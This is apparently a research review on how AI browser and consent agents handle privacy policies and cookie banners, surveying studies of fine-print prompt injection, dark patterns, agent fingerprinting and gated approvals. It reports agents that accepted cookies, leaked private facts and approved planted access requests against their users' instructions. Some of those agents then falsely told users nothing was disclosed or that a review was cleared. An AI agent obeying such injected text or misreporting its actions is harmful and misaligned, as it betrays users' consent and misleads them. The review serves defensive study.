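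*GapLeak* provides evidence that ordinary text on a vendor's page can also influence what an agent does. The study used web forms that asked for information the user had not supplied and included guidance that presented extra details as helpful. The forms contained no hidden instructions. Agents running on six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked up the missing information in sources the user had not authorised, and the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The missing information accounted for most of the disclosure, and the guidance increased it. The 37% figure can't be applied to rating policies, which is a different task from filling in forms, but in both tasks the agent works from text that the vendor wrote for its own benefit.

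### What a vague clause does to a risk score

An invented example shows why vague wording benefits vendors. Suppose an agent assigns weights of 0.6 to sharing data with advertisers, 0.3 to keeping data indefinitely and 0.1 to collecting account data. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the vendor follows the practice, adds the results and refuses consent if the total is above 0.5. The vendor follows all three practices.

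| | Weight | Plain policy | Vague policy | Vague policy, worst case assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with advertisers | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Indefinite retention | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Account data | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk score | | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Decision | | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

If the policy states the practices plainly, every probability is 1 and the score is 1.0. A vaguer policy for the same practices refers to "partners" and to keeping data "as long as necessary". The agent then puts the probability of advertising at 0.3 and of indefinite retention at 0.4, so the score is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.40 and the agent accepts.

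In this case the agent consents only if both clauses are vague. It would refuse if the vendor blurred only the advertising clause (a score of 0.58) or only the retention clause (0.82). The manipulation would be hard to spot because neither clause changes the decision alone and both look like standard legal drafting.

The agent could instead assume the worst about every unclear term, which brings the score back to 1.0. But a second vendor's lawyers might use the same vague sentences out of caution, even though the vendor doesn't share data with advertisers and deletes it after a year. Its true score would be 0.1, but the worst-case rule would also give it 1.0. Because the two texts are identical, any rule that looks only at the text will give both vendors the same score, so the agent has to choose between scoring the first too low and scoring the second too high.

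The estimate of 0.3 might be accurate on average at first, if three in ten vendors with such a clause share data with advertisers. But once vendors learned that agents accept the phrase, those that share data would have the most to gain from adopting it, and the true proportion would rise above 0.3.

I think the worst-case rule, under which an agent assumes the worst about vague wording, gives vendors better incentives. A cautious vendor can avoid the penalty by writing "we do not share your data with advertisers", while a vendor that does share data would have to lie to use that sentence. But vague wording is so common that an agent following this rule would refuse almost every vendor.

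Applying the rule only to the practice with the largest weight would be more practical. The second vendor would then need to clarify only one sentence. With advertising at 0 and the retention clause still vague, its score would be 0.22 and the agent would accept. Alternatively, the agent could ask the user about the unclear clause, as the Privacy Guardian Agent does.

### Showing agents a different policy

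A vendor could avoid the trade-off between clarity and approval by showing agents a milder policy than it shows people. It would have to recognise when an agent is requesting the page, which now looks feasible.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test websites and visited them with 12 tools, including six web agents based on language models. They recorded each visitor's network address, how its software opened an encrypted connection, its request headers, and the details its browser revealed to scripts on the page. Together, these signals distinguished all six agents from human visitors and from each other. Settings meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

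No single signal was enough to detect every agent. Agents that controlled an ordinary Chrome browser on the user's own computer opened encrypted connections much as a person's Chrome did, while ChatGPT Agent opened them in a way that no other tool in the test did. The human visits came from two of the researchers' own machines, so the experiment can't show how often a site would mistake ordinary users for agents.

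Sites might recognise PRISMe more easily than most such tools. It uses a separate program to fetch the policy with Puppeteer, a tool for automating browsers, rather than reading the copy already loaded in the user's browser. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Puppeteer running the Chromium browser produced encryption fingerprints that no other tested tool produced. A site could therefore have detected that setup before sending any text, although other versions may behave differently.

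A vendor could also keep agents from reading the policy at all. Many sites use checks that block automated visitors, for legitimate reasons. Among the language-model agents in the tests, only OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome got past every defence, and the extension did so with only one of its two models. PRISMe's program retrieved the policies of 67 of the 100 most visited sites in Germany, although the researchers mention varied page formats as a difficulty, not deliberate blocking. An agent needs a rule for policies it can't read, and accepting them would reward vendors for blocking agents.

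Besides recognising an agent's software, a site can learn facts about the user from the agent's choices. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task on one website that exposed a private fact, such as the user's trade union. The agents then did a second task on another site, where one option matched the fact and a general option worked equally well. Although users had told them not to disclose personal details to any website, the agents chose the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose that option in only 1.2% of sessions when the private fact was a different one, so the fact must have driven most of the choices. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. The websites were simple and artificial, and agents might behave differently on real ones.

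That experiment used passive websites. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built pages to draw information out of agents. Each page offered several links on different subjects, and the agent followed the one that suited its task. The next page divided that subject further. With four links on a page, the researchers correctly inferred the agent's need in 93.8% of the trials in which it responded. Over a series of pages, they reconstructed the concepts in users' questions with an F1 score of 0.89 and details of users' profiles with a score of 0.80. (F1 combines the share of the information an attacker recovers with the share of the attacker's inferences that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Four existing defences barely reduced these scores, because the agent never sends private text that a filter could catch.

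Privacy policies are well suited to this technique, although neither team tested it on one. Many consist of a short overview with links to sections on advertising, retention or children. If an agent opened only the advertising section, the vendor could guess that its user cares most about advertising and show a vaguer version of that clause. In the invented example above, that clause has a weight of 0.6.

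An agent can protect its user by retrieving the same pages whatever the user's preferences are, then selecting from them on the user's device. Liang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, which reduced both of their scores to 0.39. PRISMe's initial rating already works similarly, since it downloads the full policy for every user, but it ignores linked documents.

None of these three teams reports a vendor that has given agents a different privacy policy from the one people see, and none looked for one. An outsider could check by downloading a policy with both an ordinary browser and an agent and comparing the two texts. PRISMe displays the text it retrieved, so its users could make the same comparison, but people who install a tool to avoid reading policies are unlikely to do that.

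## How automated agents answer cookie banners

PRISMe rates a privacy policy and leaves the decision to the user. Other agents click the buttons on cookie banners themselves, so a vendor can get their consent through the banner's layout, whatever the vendor's policy.

### An agent that follows rules

Consent-O-Matic answers cookie banners by following rules, so it doesn't have to understand them. A consent management platform supplies much the same pop-up to many websites, so one rule can cover all of them. The rule must specify how to recognise the pop-up in the page's code, which switch controls which purpose (such as advertising or analytics) and which button saves the choices. The extension then sets each switch to match the user's stored preference. If a website doesn't use the standard categories, the extension tries to submit the most private settings. A large green "Accept" button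 should have no effect on the extension, because the rule doesn't take size or colour into account.

A supplier could defeat a rule by changing the banner's code, for instance by renaming the elements that the rule looks for. The extension would then fail to recognise the banner, and the user would have to answer it by hand, which is annoying but doesn't produce consent the user never gave. A subtler change, keeping all the names but reversing a switch so that "on" meant "I object", could produce such consent. The extension would then submit the opposite of the stored preference until someone noticed.

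Putting cookies in the wrong category would be harder to spot. A supplier could list an advertising cookie under a standard category such as "functional". For any user who allows functional cookies, the extension would follow the stored preference correctly and still let the advertising cookie through. P3P had the same weakness, because the agent relies on the vendor's label. A supplier would gain little by inventing a new category, since the extension answers unfamiliar ones with the most private settings.

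The developers, who include Midas Nouwens of the UK banner study, warn that users may meet pop-ups the extension can't handle yet. They don't accuse any supplier of breaking the extension's rules on purpose. Suppliers also change their code for ordinary reasons, and a broken rule looks the same either way. In both cases, a user presses a button that reports the site's address, and the developers or outside volunteers update the rules. The extension therefore always lags behind the suppliers' changes, although one new rule can fix every site that uses the same pop-up. Users would probably never report a mislabelled category, because the banner disappears as usual and they see nothing wrong.

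### Browser agents without a privacy instruction

A general browser agent has no such rules. In an early experiment on how such agents answer banners, published in July 2025 as *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl copied the website of an Austrian newspaper and asked agents to summarise the headline article. The agents ran on Browser Use, an open-source framework that lets a language model control a browser, and used three models that are now old. The researchers tested each model on each banner ten times, and the table shows how often each model accepted cookies.

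| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer that the agent could ignore | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Banner that blocked the page | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Openly manipulative banner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three banners had an "Accept All" button, but the option to deny everything was on a second screen, which no model opened. In the runs where agents did not accept, they therefore did not refuse either, and presumably left the banner unanswered.

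The manipulative banner claimed that the offer would expire automatically and that 97.3% of users chose "full activation". It got no acceptances in 30 runs, while the plain blocking banner got 28. But the sample is small. A model that accepted one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of never accepting in ten runs. The result also doesn't show that the models were protecting their users' wishes, because the prompt didn't mention privacy and the models may have taken the text for a scam.

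In a much larger experiment, *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents readily accepted cookies. The researchers ran 24,120 trials with Browser Use on mock websites that showed a blocking consent banner as soon as they loaded. They varied the model (six, from 2024 and 2025), the banner design, the type of site and the instructions. Without a privacy instruction, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the banner, ranging from 70.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 98.0% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures leave out trials without an explicit answer, so the share of all visits that ended in acceptance was probably lower.

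The researchers call the result "invisible consent" because the user never sees the decision being made. They doubt that it is valid under the GDPR. Tracking systems often treat the consent signal as permission anyway, and users who want to withdraw consent later usually have to find a settings page.

An agent tested on real websites also usually gave consent. In one part of *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) logged what a Browser Use agent clicked on 445 popular sites. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and had instructions to visit ten pages per site and dismiss any overlays in the way. It made 273 clicks related to consent, including 201 explicit acceptances and 47 weaker ones, such as pressing "OK". It opened the settings 23 times and rejected once.

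The instruction to dismiss overlays probably encouraged the agent to choose the quickest way to close a banner, and a larger model might have behaved differently. The crawl also ran from the United States, where banners are less common than in the EU. Still, the agent's consent clicks affected what sites loaded. On 69 sites, the researchers could compare consent clicks that had registered with the site against ordinary clicks that loaded a page. Within ten seconds of a consent click, scripts arrived from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, most of them in advertising, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click.

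The same study compared its agents with 26 human visitors. On pages with a consent management platform, the agents encountered nearly twice as many tracking organisations as the people did. The agents also stayed on each page much longer. When the researchers cut the Browser Use agent's records to the length of the human visits, the gap across all shared pages disappeared, so consent clicks can't fully explain it. The researchers didn't record how the people answered the banners.

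How much accepting cookies affects the user's privacy also depends on where the browser runs. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commercial agents and explains that some agents work in the user's main browser profile, while others run a browser on a remote server. A tracking cookie in the user's own profile can be linked to years of browsing history. In a temporary remote browser, there is much less to link it to, unless the agent signs in to the user's accounts.

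### Why capable agents may accept more

Dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, may partly explain this clicking. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built four mock websites (a shop, a news site, a music service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on one at a time. Six agents running on GPT-4o attempted ordinary tasks on these sites, such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle. With one pattern active, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

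The agents that completed the most tasks also fell for the patterns most often. Skyvern and Browser Use completed more than 70% of the tasks on sites without the patterns, and fell for the patterns in 72% and 69% of runs, respectively. WebArena completed only 31% of the tasks and fell for the patterns in 15% of runs, but its lower rate was not due to good judgement. In most of the 50 recordings reviewed of weaker agents failing the task and avoiding the pattern, the agent had got stuck at a pop-up or given up before reaching the pattern.

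One of the 14 patterns was a cookie pop-up with a blue "Accept All" button and the option to reject hidden behind "more options". The study gives no separate rate for this pattern, but groups it with three others that make refusing laborious. Two of those also ask for personal data, and the third sells a subscription. Skyvern fell for this group in 94% of runs and Browser Use in 89%, while the average for all six agents was 52%.

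An agent that treats a pop-up as an obstacle will pick whatever removes it, which can mean spending money. In the newspaper experiment, the agents never bought a subscription just to read an article, but when Nitu and colleagues asked them to enter a prize draw that required a paid subscription, they bought one in 27 of 30 runs.

Consent agents don't always get worse as models improve. In the trials by Saito and colleagues, the model that accepted most often was GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest and smallest. Ersoy and colleagues found that the software around the model also matters. Of all the combinations they tested, GPT-4o had the highest rate when it ran in Skyvern and the lowest when it ran in Agent-E. Their study also had no human comparison group, as their reviewers pointed out, so the 41% isn't evidence that agents are easier to fool than people.

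### How the banner's design changes the answer

Saito and colleagues tested nine banner designs. The table shows acceptance rates for seven of them, first without a privacy instruction and then with one to deny all cookies.

| Banner design | No privacy instruction | Told to deny all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| No button for declining | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Options ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
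| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Accept button highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| "Consequence banner" | 24.6% | 2.8% |

When the agents had no instruction, the banner's design affected their answer more than the choice of model did. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for design and 0.26 for model. Much of that difference comes from the designs that favour privacy, because acceptance was already 92% with the control banner and the manipulative designs had little room to raise it. The agents accepted 62% of the time even when the decline button was highlighted, so they weren't simply clicking whatever stood out. The consequence banner, which presumably spells out what accepting leads to, discouraged them far more.

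The result for manipulative language contradicts the newspaper experiment, where pushy text made every model less likely to consent. The two teams used different models and different wording, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The newspaper experiment's banner was deliberately crude, with sensational and conflicting claims. A vendor might lose consent by writing text that reads like a scam, but the larger experiment gives no reason to expect ordinary pressure to have the same effect.

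Vendors can also make one answer easier for software to find. In the advertising part of the newspaper experiment, the Browser Use agents never clicked a banner whose "Order Now" button was only part of the image. When Nitu and colleagues laid a real button over the same banner, the three models clicked it in seven, seven and five of ten runs each. In a related result, Ersoy and colleagues changed the underlying code of a subscription pop-up, in some versions by replacing the text with images of text, and the three agents that had fallen for it did so less often.

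Together, these results suggest an attack that neither team tried on a consent banner. A vendor could make "Accept" a normal button and "Reject" an image with no description in the code. A person, or a regulator looking at a screenshot, would see two equal buttons, but an agent that reads the code might identify only "Accept". Agents that work from screenshots would be more likely to find both.

An agent that ignores one manipulative pop-up can still be manipulated when several appear together. Browser Use ignored a request for donations on the mock news site when that was the only dark pattern. With three other patterns active, it opened pop-ups with no clear plan, clicked on things behind them and pressed "donate now". Many real sites show a cookie banner alongside a newsletter form and a subscription offer, so tests with a single banner may overestimate how well agents resist manipulation.

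### Telling the agent to refuse

The simplest defence is to tell the agent the user's preference. When Saito and colleagues added the sentence "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy" to the task, the acceptance rate fell from 84.5% to 14.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 88.1% to 1.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 85.2% to 2.7%. GPT-4o-mini still accepted cookies in 46.7% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 25.6%, although Pro is larger and more expensive than Flash.

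So most of the easy acceptance came from agents that had no preference to follow. But agents explicitly told not to accept still did so 14.4% of the time, which is a high rate. An agent that answered banners on 100 sites would disobey its user about 14 times at that rate, though the real number could differ because sites don't use the nine designs equally often.

The instruction was least effective against designs that changed the available choices. Even with it, acceptance was 37.3% for pre-ticked options and 46.7% when the decline button was missing, compared with 12.1% for manipulative language. An agent that knows what its user wants can disregard persuasive text, but it can't press a missing button, and it may save pre-ticked options without noticing them. Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawl showed that missing decline buttons remain common, and "deny all" doesn't cover sites without one.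 Agents need a further rule for these sites, such as to search the settings first, and to leave the site or ask the user if that fails.

Warnings were less effective in the study by Ersoy and colleagues, which tested general cautions, examples of deceptive designs and exact directions for avoiding a particular trap. Even the exact directions reduced the agents' susceptibility by only about 32%, to 43%. The test was small, and neither of its two tasks involved the cookie pop-up. Refusing cookies may also be easier than those tasks, one of which required the agent to notice a warranty that the shop had slipped into the basket.

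Newer models don't reliably follow privacy instructions either. *GapLeak* tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents told to use only the sources their user had authorised completed just 30% of their tasks, and still disclosed something unauthorised in 77% of the tasks they completed. Checking every field immediately before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the completion rate further. An agent could check a banner the same way, comparing every switch with the user profile before it presses "save".

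Such a check would matter most for users whose preferences are more complicated than "deny all". Someone who allows analytics but refuses advertising needs an agent that opens the settings and changes individual switches. No agent opened the settings in the newspaper experiment, and on live sites the settings accounted for 23 of 273 clicks.

### Asking the user, or using a separate program

Some agents ask the user how to respond to a cookie banner. Ukani and colleagues report that Project Mariner, a research prototype from Google, does this. Asking prevents the agent from consenting without the user's knowledge, but it also brings back the interruptions that made people want an agent. The user's answer may not be a good one either, because people can be manipulated too. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), a study of attacks on agents that operate a screen, found that people fell for many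 of the same tricks as the agents.

Sometimes the agent provider decides how to answer a permission request before the request reaches the model. The agents in the newspaper experiment couldn't operate the browser's own prompt for sharing the user's location. Browser Use approved location requests in advance, so the prompt never appeared. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that the company has since replaced, rejected them automatically. A user who knew only which model was running could not have predicted either outcome. Sakib and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks let users explicitly choose how consent is handled.

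An agent could first pass each banner to a rule-based program like Consent-O-Matic and use its language model only for pop-ups that no rule covers. The model would ask the user when it couldn't find a way to refuse. Persuasive wording and highlighted buttons would then have no effect on how the agent answers most banners. A banner supplier could still change its code so that the rules no longer match and the agent has to use the language model, so the model would need a strict default for unfamiliar banners.

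## Instructions hidden in privacy policies and consent pages

Vague wording and lopsided banners lead an agent to a wrong judgement. In an indirect prompt injection, the agent makes no judgement and obeys an instruction that someone has planted in the text.

### Why legal text suits the attack

Language models are vulnerable to this attack because they receive everything as one sequence of text. The agent provider's instructions usually come first, followed by the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far. Models are trained to prioritize instructions from the provider and the user, but this is only a learned tendency, and a sentence from a web page can sometimes override it.

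An attacker can hide the instruction from people. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, describes a growing trend of authors embedding instructions in their documents, for instance in white text. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, lists other hiding places, including tiny fonts, document metadata, images and invisible characters. An agent that extracts the words from a page's code also gets the white text, while an agent that works only from screenshots would probably miss it.

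Fine-print injection is an attack that places instructions for a language model in long legal text, such as a privacy policy. The attacker may not need to make the instructions invisible, because visitors expect to see a policy and hardly any of them read it. One extra clause among several thousand words is almost as easy to miss as white text on a white page. A language model, by contrast, processes the whole document, and it may be more inclined to comply because legal language sounds authoritative.

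Legitimate policies also contain instructions, such as directions to visit a certain page and enter an email address to opt out of advertising. A useful consent agent should be able to follow these directions, but a filter that deleted every command from a policy would remove them. A malicious clause can take the same form, directing the reader to a page that requests personal details. The agent has to work out whether the step serves its user, but the only explanation on the page comes from the vendor.

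### Fine print and older browser agents

The main experiment on fine-print injection is *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025). The researchers took 39 tasks from an existing collection for web agents, all of which required personal information, on 19 websites in fields such as healthcare and government. They made six altered versions of each task's page, 234 in total, and tested six agents on all of them. One was OpenAI's Operator, and the other five ran on Browser Use with different models. The newest of those models came out in March 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of agents.

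Each agent's prompt told it to be privacy-conscious and to maintain the highest level of discretion. The prompt also contained an invented person's details, including a credit score, an income and a health insurance number, so the agent had something to leak. The researchers did not test the agents without the privacy instructions, so it is unknown how much those instructions helped.

In the fine-print version, a long privacy policy popped up before the agent had finished the task. One clause was an instruction to visit another website and supply personal information, and the surrounding text gave reasons such as verifying the reader's identity. The attack succeeded if the agent obeyed, for example by opening the site and entering information unrelated to the task.

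The table gives the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the manipulation achieved its aim) for four of the six alterations. In the "irrelevant field" version, the form openly asked for something it didn't need, such as a credit score. In the "phishing link" version, a link led to a page that did the same. The last column shows how many of the fine-print tasks the agent completed.

| | Fine print | Irrelevant field | Phishing link | Deceptive default | Fine-print tasks completed |
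|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 17.95% | 7.69% | 0% | 74.36% | 48.72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.03% | 25.64% | 2.56% | 100% | 74.36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.97% | 17.95% | 5.13% | 94.87% | 79.49% |
| GPT-4o | 66.67% | 23.08% | 38.46% | 97.44% | 97.44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.79% | 25.64% | 28.21% | 100% | 74.36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.36% | 76.92% | 38.46% | 87.18% | 87.18% |

Fine print worked better than the two blunter requests on every agent except Claude, which filled in the irrelevant field in 30 of 39 runs and followed the fine print in 29. The researchers think the policy worked because it gave a plausible reason for the request, while the other two requests appeared without context. That seems likely, but the policy also differed from the other versions in length and legal style, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

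Operator looks much safer than the other agents, partly because it completed only 19 of the 39 fine-print tasks. The researchers say it stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met potentially sensitive information, even when the task required that information. The attack succeeded in seven of its runs, or 18%. If all seven were among the completed tasks, the rate for those tasks would be 37%, compared with at least 55% for Gemini on the same assumption. So Operator was probably more resistant, but by less than the overall rates suggest. Even an 18% success rate could be worthwhile for a vendor, which can show the same clause to every visiting agent at no extra cost.

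The researchers conclude that more capable agents are easier to manipulate, but their evidence comes mostly from Operator. Among the other five agents, Gemini and DeepSeek each completed 29 fine-print tasks, yet the attack succeeded 16 times against Gemini and 28 against DeepSeek.

It is also unclear what the agents saw. The full paper describes all of them as working from screenshots, without access to the page's underlying structure. But Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 are text-only models, so they must have received the page in some other form. Their results may therefore be weak evidence of how agents that look at the screen would behave.

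The experiment measured leaked information, but a vendor seeking consent needs only one click on "Accept", on a page where the agent already expects to click something. An instruction to do that would probably succeed more often than one that sends the agent to an unfamiliar website, though the study didn't test this.

### Switches left on, and a conflict over the human results

The deceptive default was a switch that signed the user up for a paid VIP membership unless someone turned it off. It succeeded in 74% to 100% of agent runs. A related alteration used emotional language to persuade the visitor to turn such a switch on, which the researchers call manipulative friction. It succeeded at most once in 39 runs with each agent.

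Both results could come from an agent that leaves every setting unchanged. Such an agent would fail the first test and pass the second without resisting any persuasion. A vendor would get more consent from it by switching options on in advance than by arguing for them, which is consistent with the results for pre-ticked banners.

Operator's 74% for deceptive defaults is harder to interpret. The attack was supposed to count as successful only if the switch was still on when the agent submitted the form. Operator completed 16 of the 39 tasks in this condition, but the attack was counted as successful in 29, so at least 13 of those successes came from runs where Operator didn't finish the task. Some of these runs might not have led to a real subscription.

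The researchers also gave the altered pages to 39 people recruited online and paid $3 each. The participants used invented identities and were told to avoid privacy violations. All but one accepted the policy containing the malicious clause, and 35 (89.74%) entered the sensitive information. People may be less careful with a fictional credit score than with their own, so the rate would probably be lower in real life. The later discussion of the Privacy Guardian Agent covers what this result means for human oversight.

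The full paper reports conflicting human results for the other two tests. Its text gives rates of 35.90% for deceptive defaults and 66.67% for friction, but its table gives 76.92% and 69.23%. A later poster version repeats only the table's figures and does not explain the discrepancy.

The difference for friction is a single participant, but the difference for defaults changes the conclusion. The researchers argue that people notice unwanted defaults that agents miss. If the correct figure is 35.90%, people did far better than any agent, but if it is 76.92%, they did slightly worse than Operator and not much better than Claude. The claim that people are good at spotting defaults deserves little weight until someone publishes the underlying data.

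### Legal notices that vouch for bad code

An injected instruction can also change what an agent concludes about a document. In 2025, the security company Pangea tested this on a task unrelated to consent, asking a model whether a computer program was safe. The program contained a reverse shell, code that gives an outsider control of the computer, and a comment telling the model to call the program safe. Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* calls the technique LegalPwn.

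When the comment contained only this instruction, all 12 models that Pangea tested flagged the program as malicious. The testers then put the same instruction inside a mock legal notice, such as a copyright warning, a software licence or terms of service, and several models called the program safe.

This comparison is the most useful part of Pangea's report, because the instruction itself stayed the same. But the mock legal notices also ordered the model to comply and to keep the notice secret from the user. A fairer test would have included the same extra orders in ordinary language. Pangea also reports its results as ticks in a table, so a model that failed once looks the same as one that would fail every time.

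System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, had mixed effects. An ordinary prompt that asked the model to review code and warn of vulnerabilities helped some models and made others worse. When the prompt put the safety of the code above everything else, even the user's wishes, the only attack that succeeded was a more elaborate instruction given to GPT-4o.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Pangea sells a product that detects prompt injections, so it had an interest in showing that the models needed help. It reports that the product caught every attack in the tests. Second, reviewing code differs from judging a privacy policy. A model looking for malware has something concrete to find, and the reverse shell stays in the code no matter what someone writes in the comment. A false reassurance in a privacy policy can be much harder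 to check, because the evidence of what the company really does is outside the policy.

The results also don't reliably carry over from one task to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of Pangea's attacks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released between the two, followed instructions in the fine print in 74% of runs when it was filling in forms. The models and instructions differed between the tests, but a model looking for threats may well be more suspicious than the same model trying to finish an errand, so an agent provider can't rely on a good score from a different kind of test.

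### Approving access that the task never mentioned

Hossen's experiment, *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026), comes closest to a real consent decision. It used newer models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, again on Browser Use. The test server treated the agents' browser as already signed in to the user's account, so any approval the agents gave counted as the user's own.

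In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on that page claims that the export can't proceed until someone clears an access review, and links to the review. There, an outside application requests access to the company's workspace, and the only button is "Approve access". In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any setup tasks listed in a guide. A note in the guide supplies an outside web address that is to receive the account's billing events from then on. (Developers call such an address a webhook.)

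The notes presented the approval as a step towards the result the user wanted, which is probably why they worked so well. They did not tell the agent to disregard its user. All 73 undefended attack runs succeeded, with 53 ending in an approval and 20 in a registered address. The approval page always displayed a code containing the word "privileged". In ten of the runs, the page also included an instruction to check the details before approving, and the agents approved anyway. In one run, GPT-5.5 told its user that the access review was now cleared and the export could go ahead.

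Hossen describes the agent as a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program that holds authority from one party but lets another decide what to use it on. The user's signed-in session gives the agent authority to approve, the page determines what it approves, and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that request. A cookie banner can exploit the same gap, but it can usually be refused, whereas these agents could only approve or leave.

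#### The controls

In 92 control runs, the page carried a harmless note instead, and no agent sent a request. This suggests the agents weren't approving things on their own initiative. But in the access scenario, the harmless page also lacked the link to the review, so the agents had no easy way to reach it. The webhook scenario gives cleaner evidence because the link to the settings page stayed in place, and the agents still sent no request in 20 runs.

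In another control, the user authorised access to one account, but the page asked for access to a different account with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the page's request in all five runs. GPT-5.5 didn't approve it in any of eight runs, and told the user that the accounts didn't match.

GPT-5.5 could compare a request with its user's wishes when the user had named an account, but it approved access in all eight attack runs where the user asked only for a summary. It did not treat the user's silence about access as a refusal, and most agents will have to interpret that kind of silence.

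#### An instruction and a gate

The first defence was an instruction in the agent's prompt to treat text on web pages as untrusted, give an approval only when the user's task authorises it, and refuse unrelated requests. Hossen tested it only with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the access scenario. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, and the agent failed to complete one of ten approvals that its user had requested.

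The same instruction worked much better on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. That version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used the standard vocabulary of permission screens. Each version had only ten runs, but the large gap suggests that testing on labelled pages can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker won't label its own text as untrusted.

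The second defence moved the decision from the model to the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of the approvals that the user's task allows. Each entry names the application, the account and the extent of access, or in the other scenario the exact web address. The service completes an agent's request only if it is on the list. If the user asked for a summary, the list is empty and the service rejects every request.

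The paper reports that in all 70 runs with this gate in place, the agent followed the malicious note and sent the request, and the service rejected it. The runs covered both models and both scenarios, along with three designs of the approval page that Hossen tried with Claude Haiku 4.5. Three more planned runs failed to start during a browser outage. The agents were therefore just as easy to manipulate as before. They often tried again after a rejection, sending 103 requests in total.

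The gate was certain to reject every attack because *E* was empty in each one. The more informative result is that it allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. That success depended on a simple setup, in which the program that worked out *E* from the user's task recognised only two fixed forms of request. A program written for ordinary language would make mistakes. A real service would also need to know that an agent was controlling the session, and to receive *E* through a channel that the page couldn't influence.

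The bigger problem for consent agents is that a vendor that wrote the instruction may also run the consent page, and it has no reason to install a check that rejects consent it wants. Hossen could rely on an honest service, but here the check would have to run on the user's side. Hossen suggests that this could work for webhooks, where the agent's outgoing request contains the whole address, but an access approval may refer to details that only the service holds. This reference covers designs for user-side checks later.

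#### Small print and the agent's report

The attack's success also depended on the note's wording and placement. Using the version of the pages with labels, Hossen compared a direct note in the main text with a less direct one in a small-print aside. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in ten of ten runs with the direct note and four of ten with the less direct one. For GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, approvals fell from four in ten to none.

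Fine print did succeed in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, but there the policy popped up in front of the form, and the agent had to deal with it before continuing. A clause that people easily overlook can still be in a place where the agent can't avoid it. A vendor can arrange that more easily with a consent pop-up than with a policy linked at the bottom of the page. However, Hossen changed both the wording and the position of the note, so the position alone may not explain the drop.

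The attacker's message usually reached the user even when the action was blocked. In 49 of the 53 blocked access attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step for the user, usually in the note's own words. In two more, it claimed that the access had been approved. A user who trusts the answer might then approve the request, and the service would have no reason to refuse it. An agent that escalates a suspicious consent request could likewise present the vendor's argument as its own advice.

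### Hidden instructions outside the laboratory

People with something to gain have already tried hiding instructions to AI models in real documents. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes the clearest case, from a lawsuit in Connecticut. Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, put instructions in tiny white type in a July 2026 filing, telling any AI model that processed the document to agree with it. The court noticed unusual white space on the page, looked more closely and found the text.

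Connecticut's courts don't use AI to process filings, so the instructions had no effect there. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., sanctioned Elliott anyway in a decision of 6 August, which Berman (2026) discusses in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, Spader considered the attempt itself wrong and ordered Elliott to file on paper and in person from then on. He reasoned that a filing's integrity depends on the reader seeing what the filer wrote, with no hidden second message.

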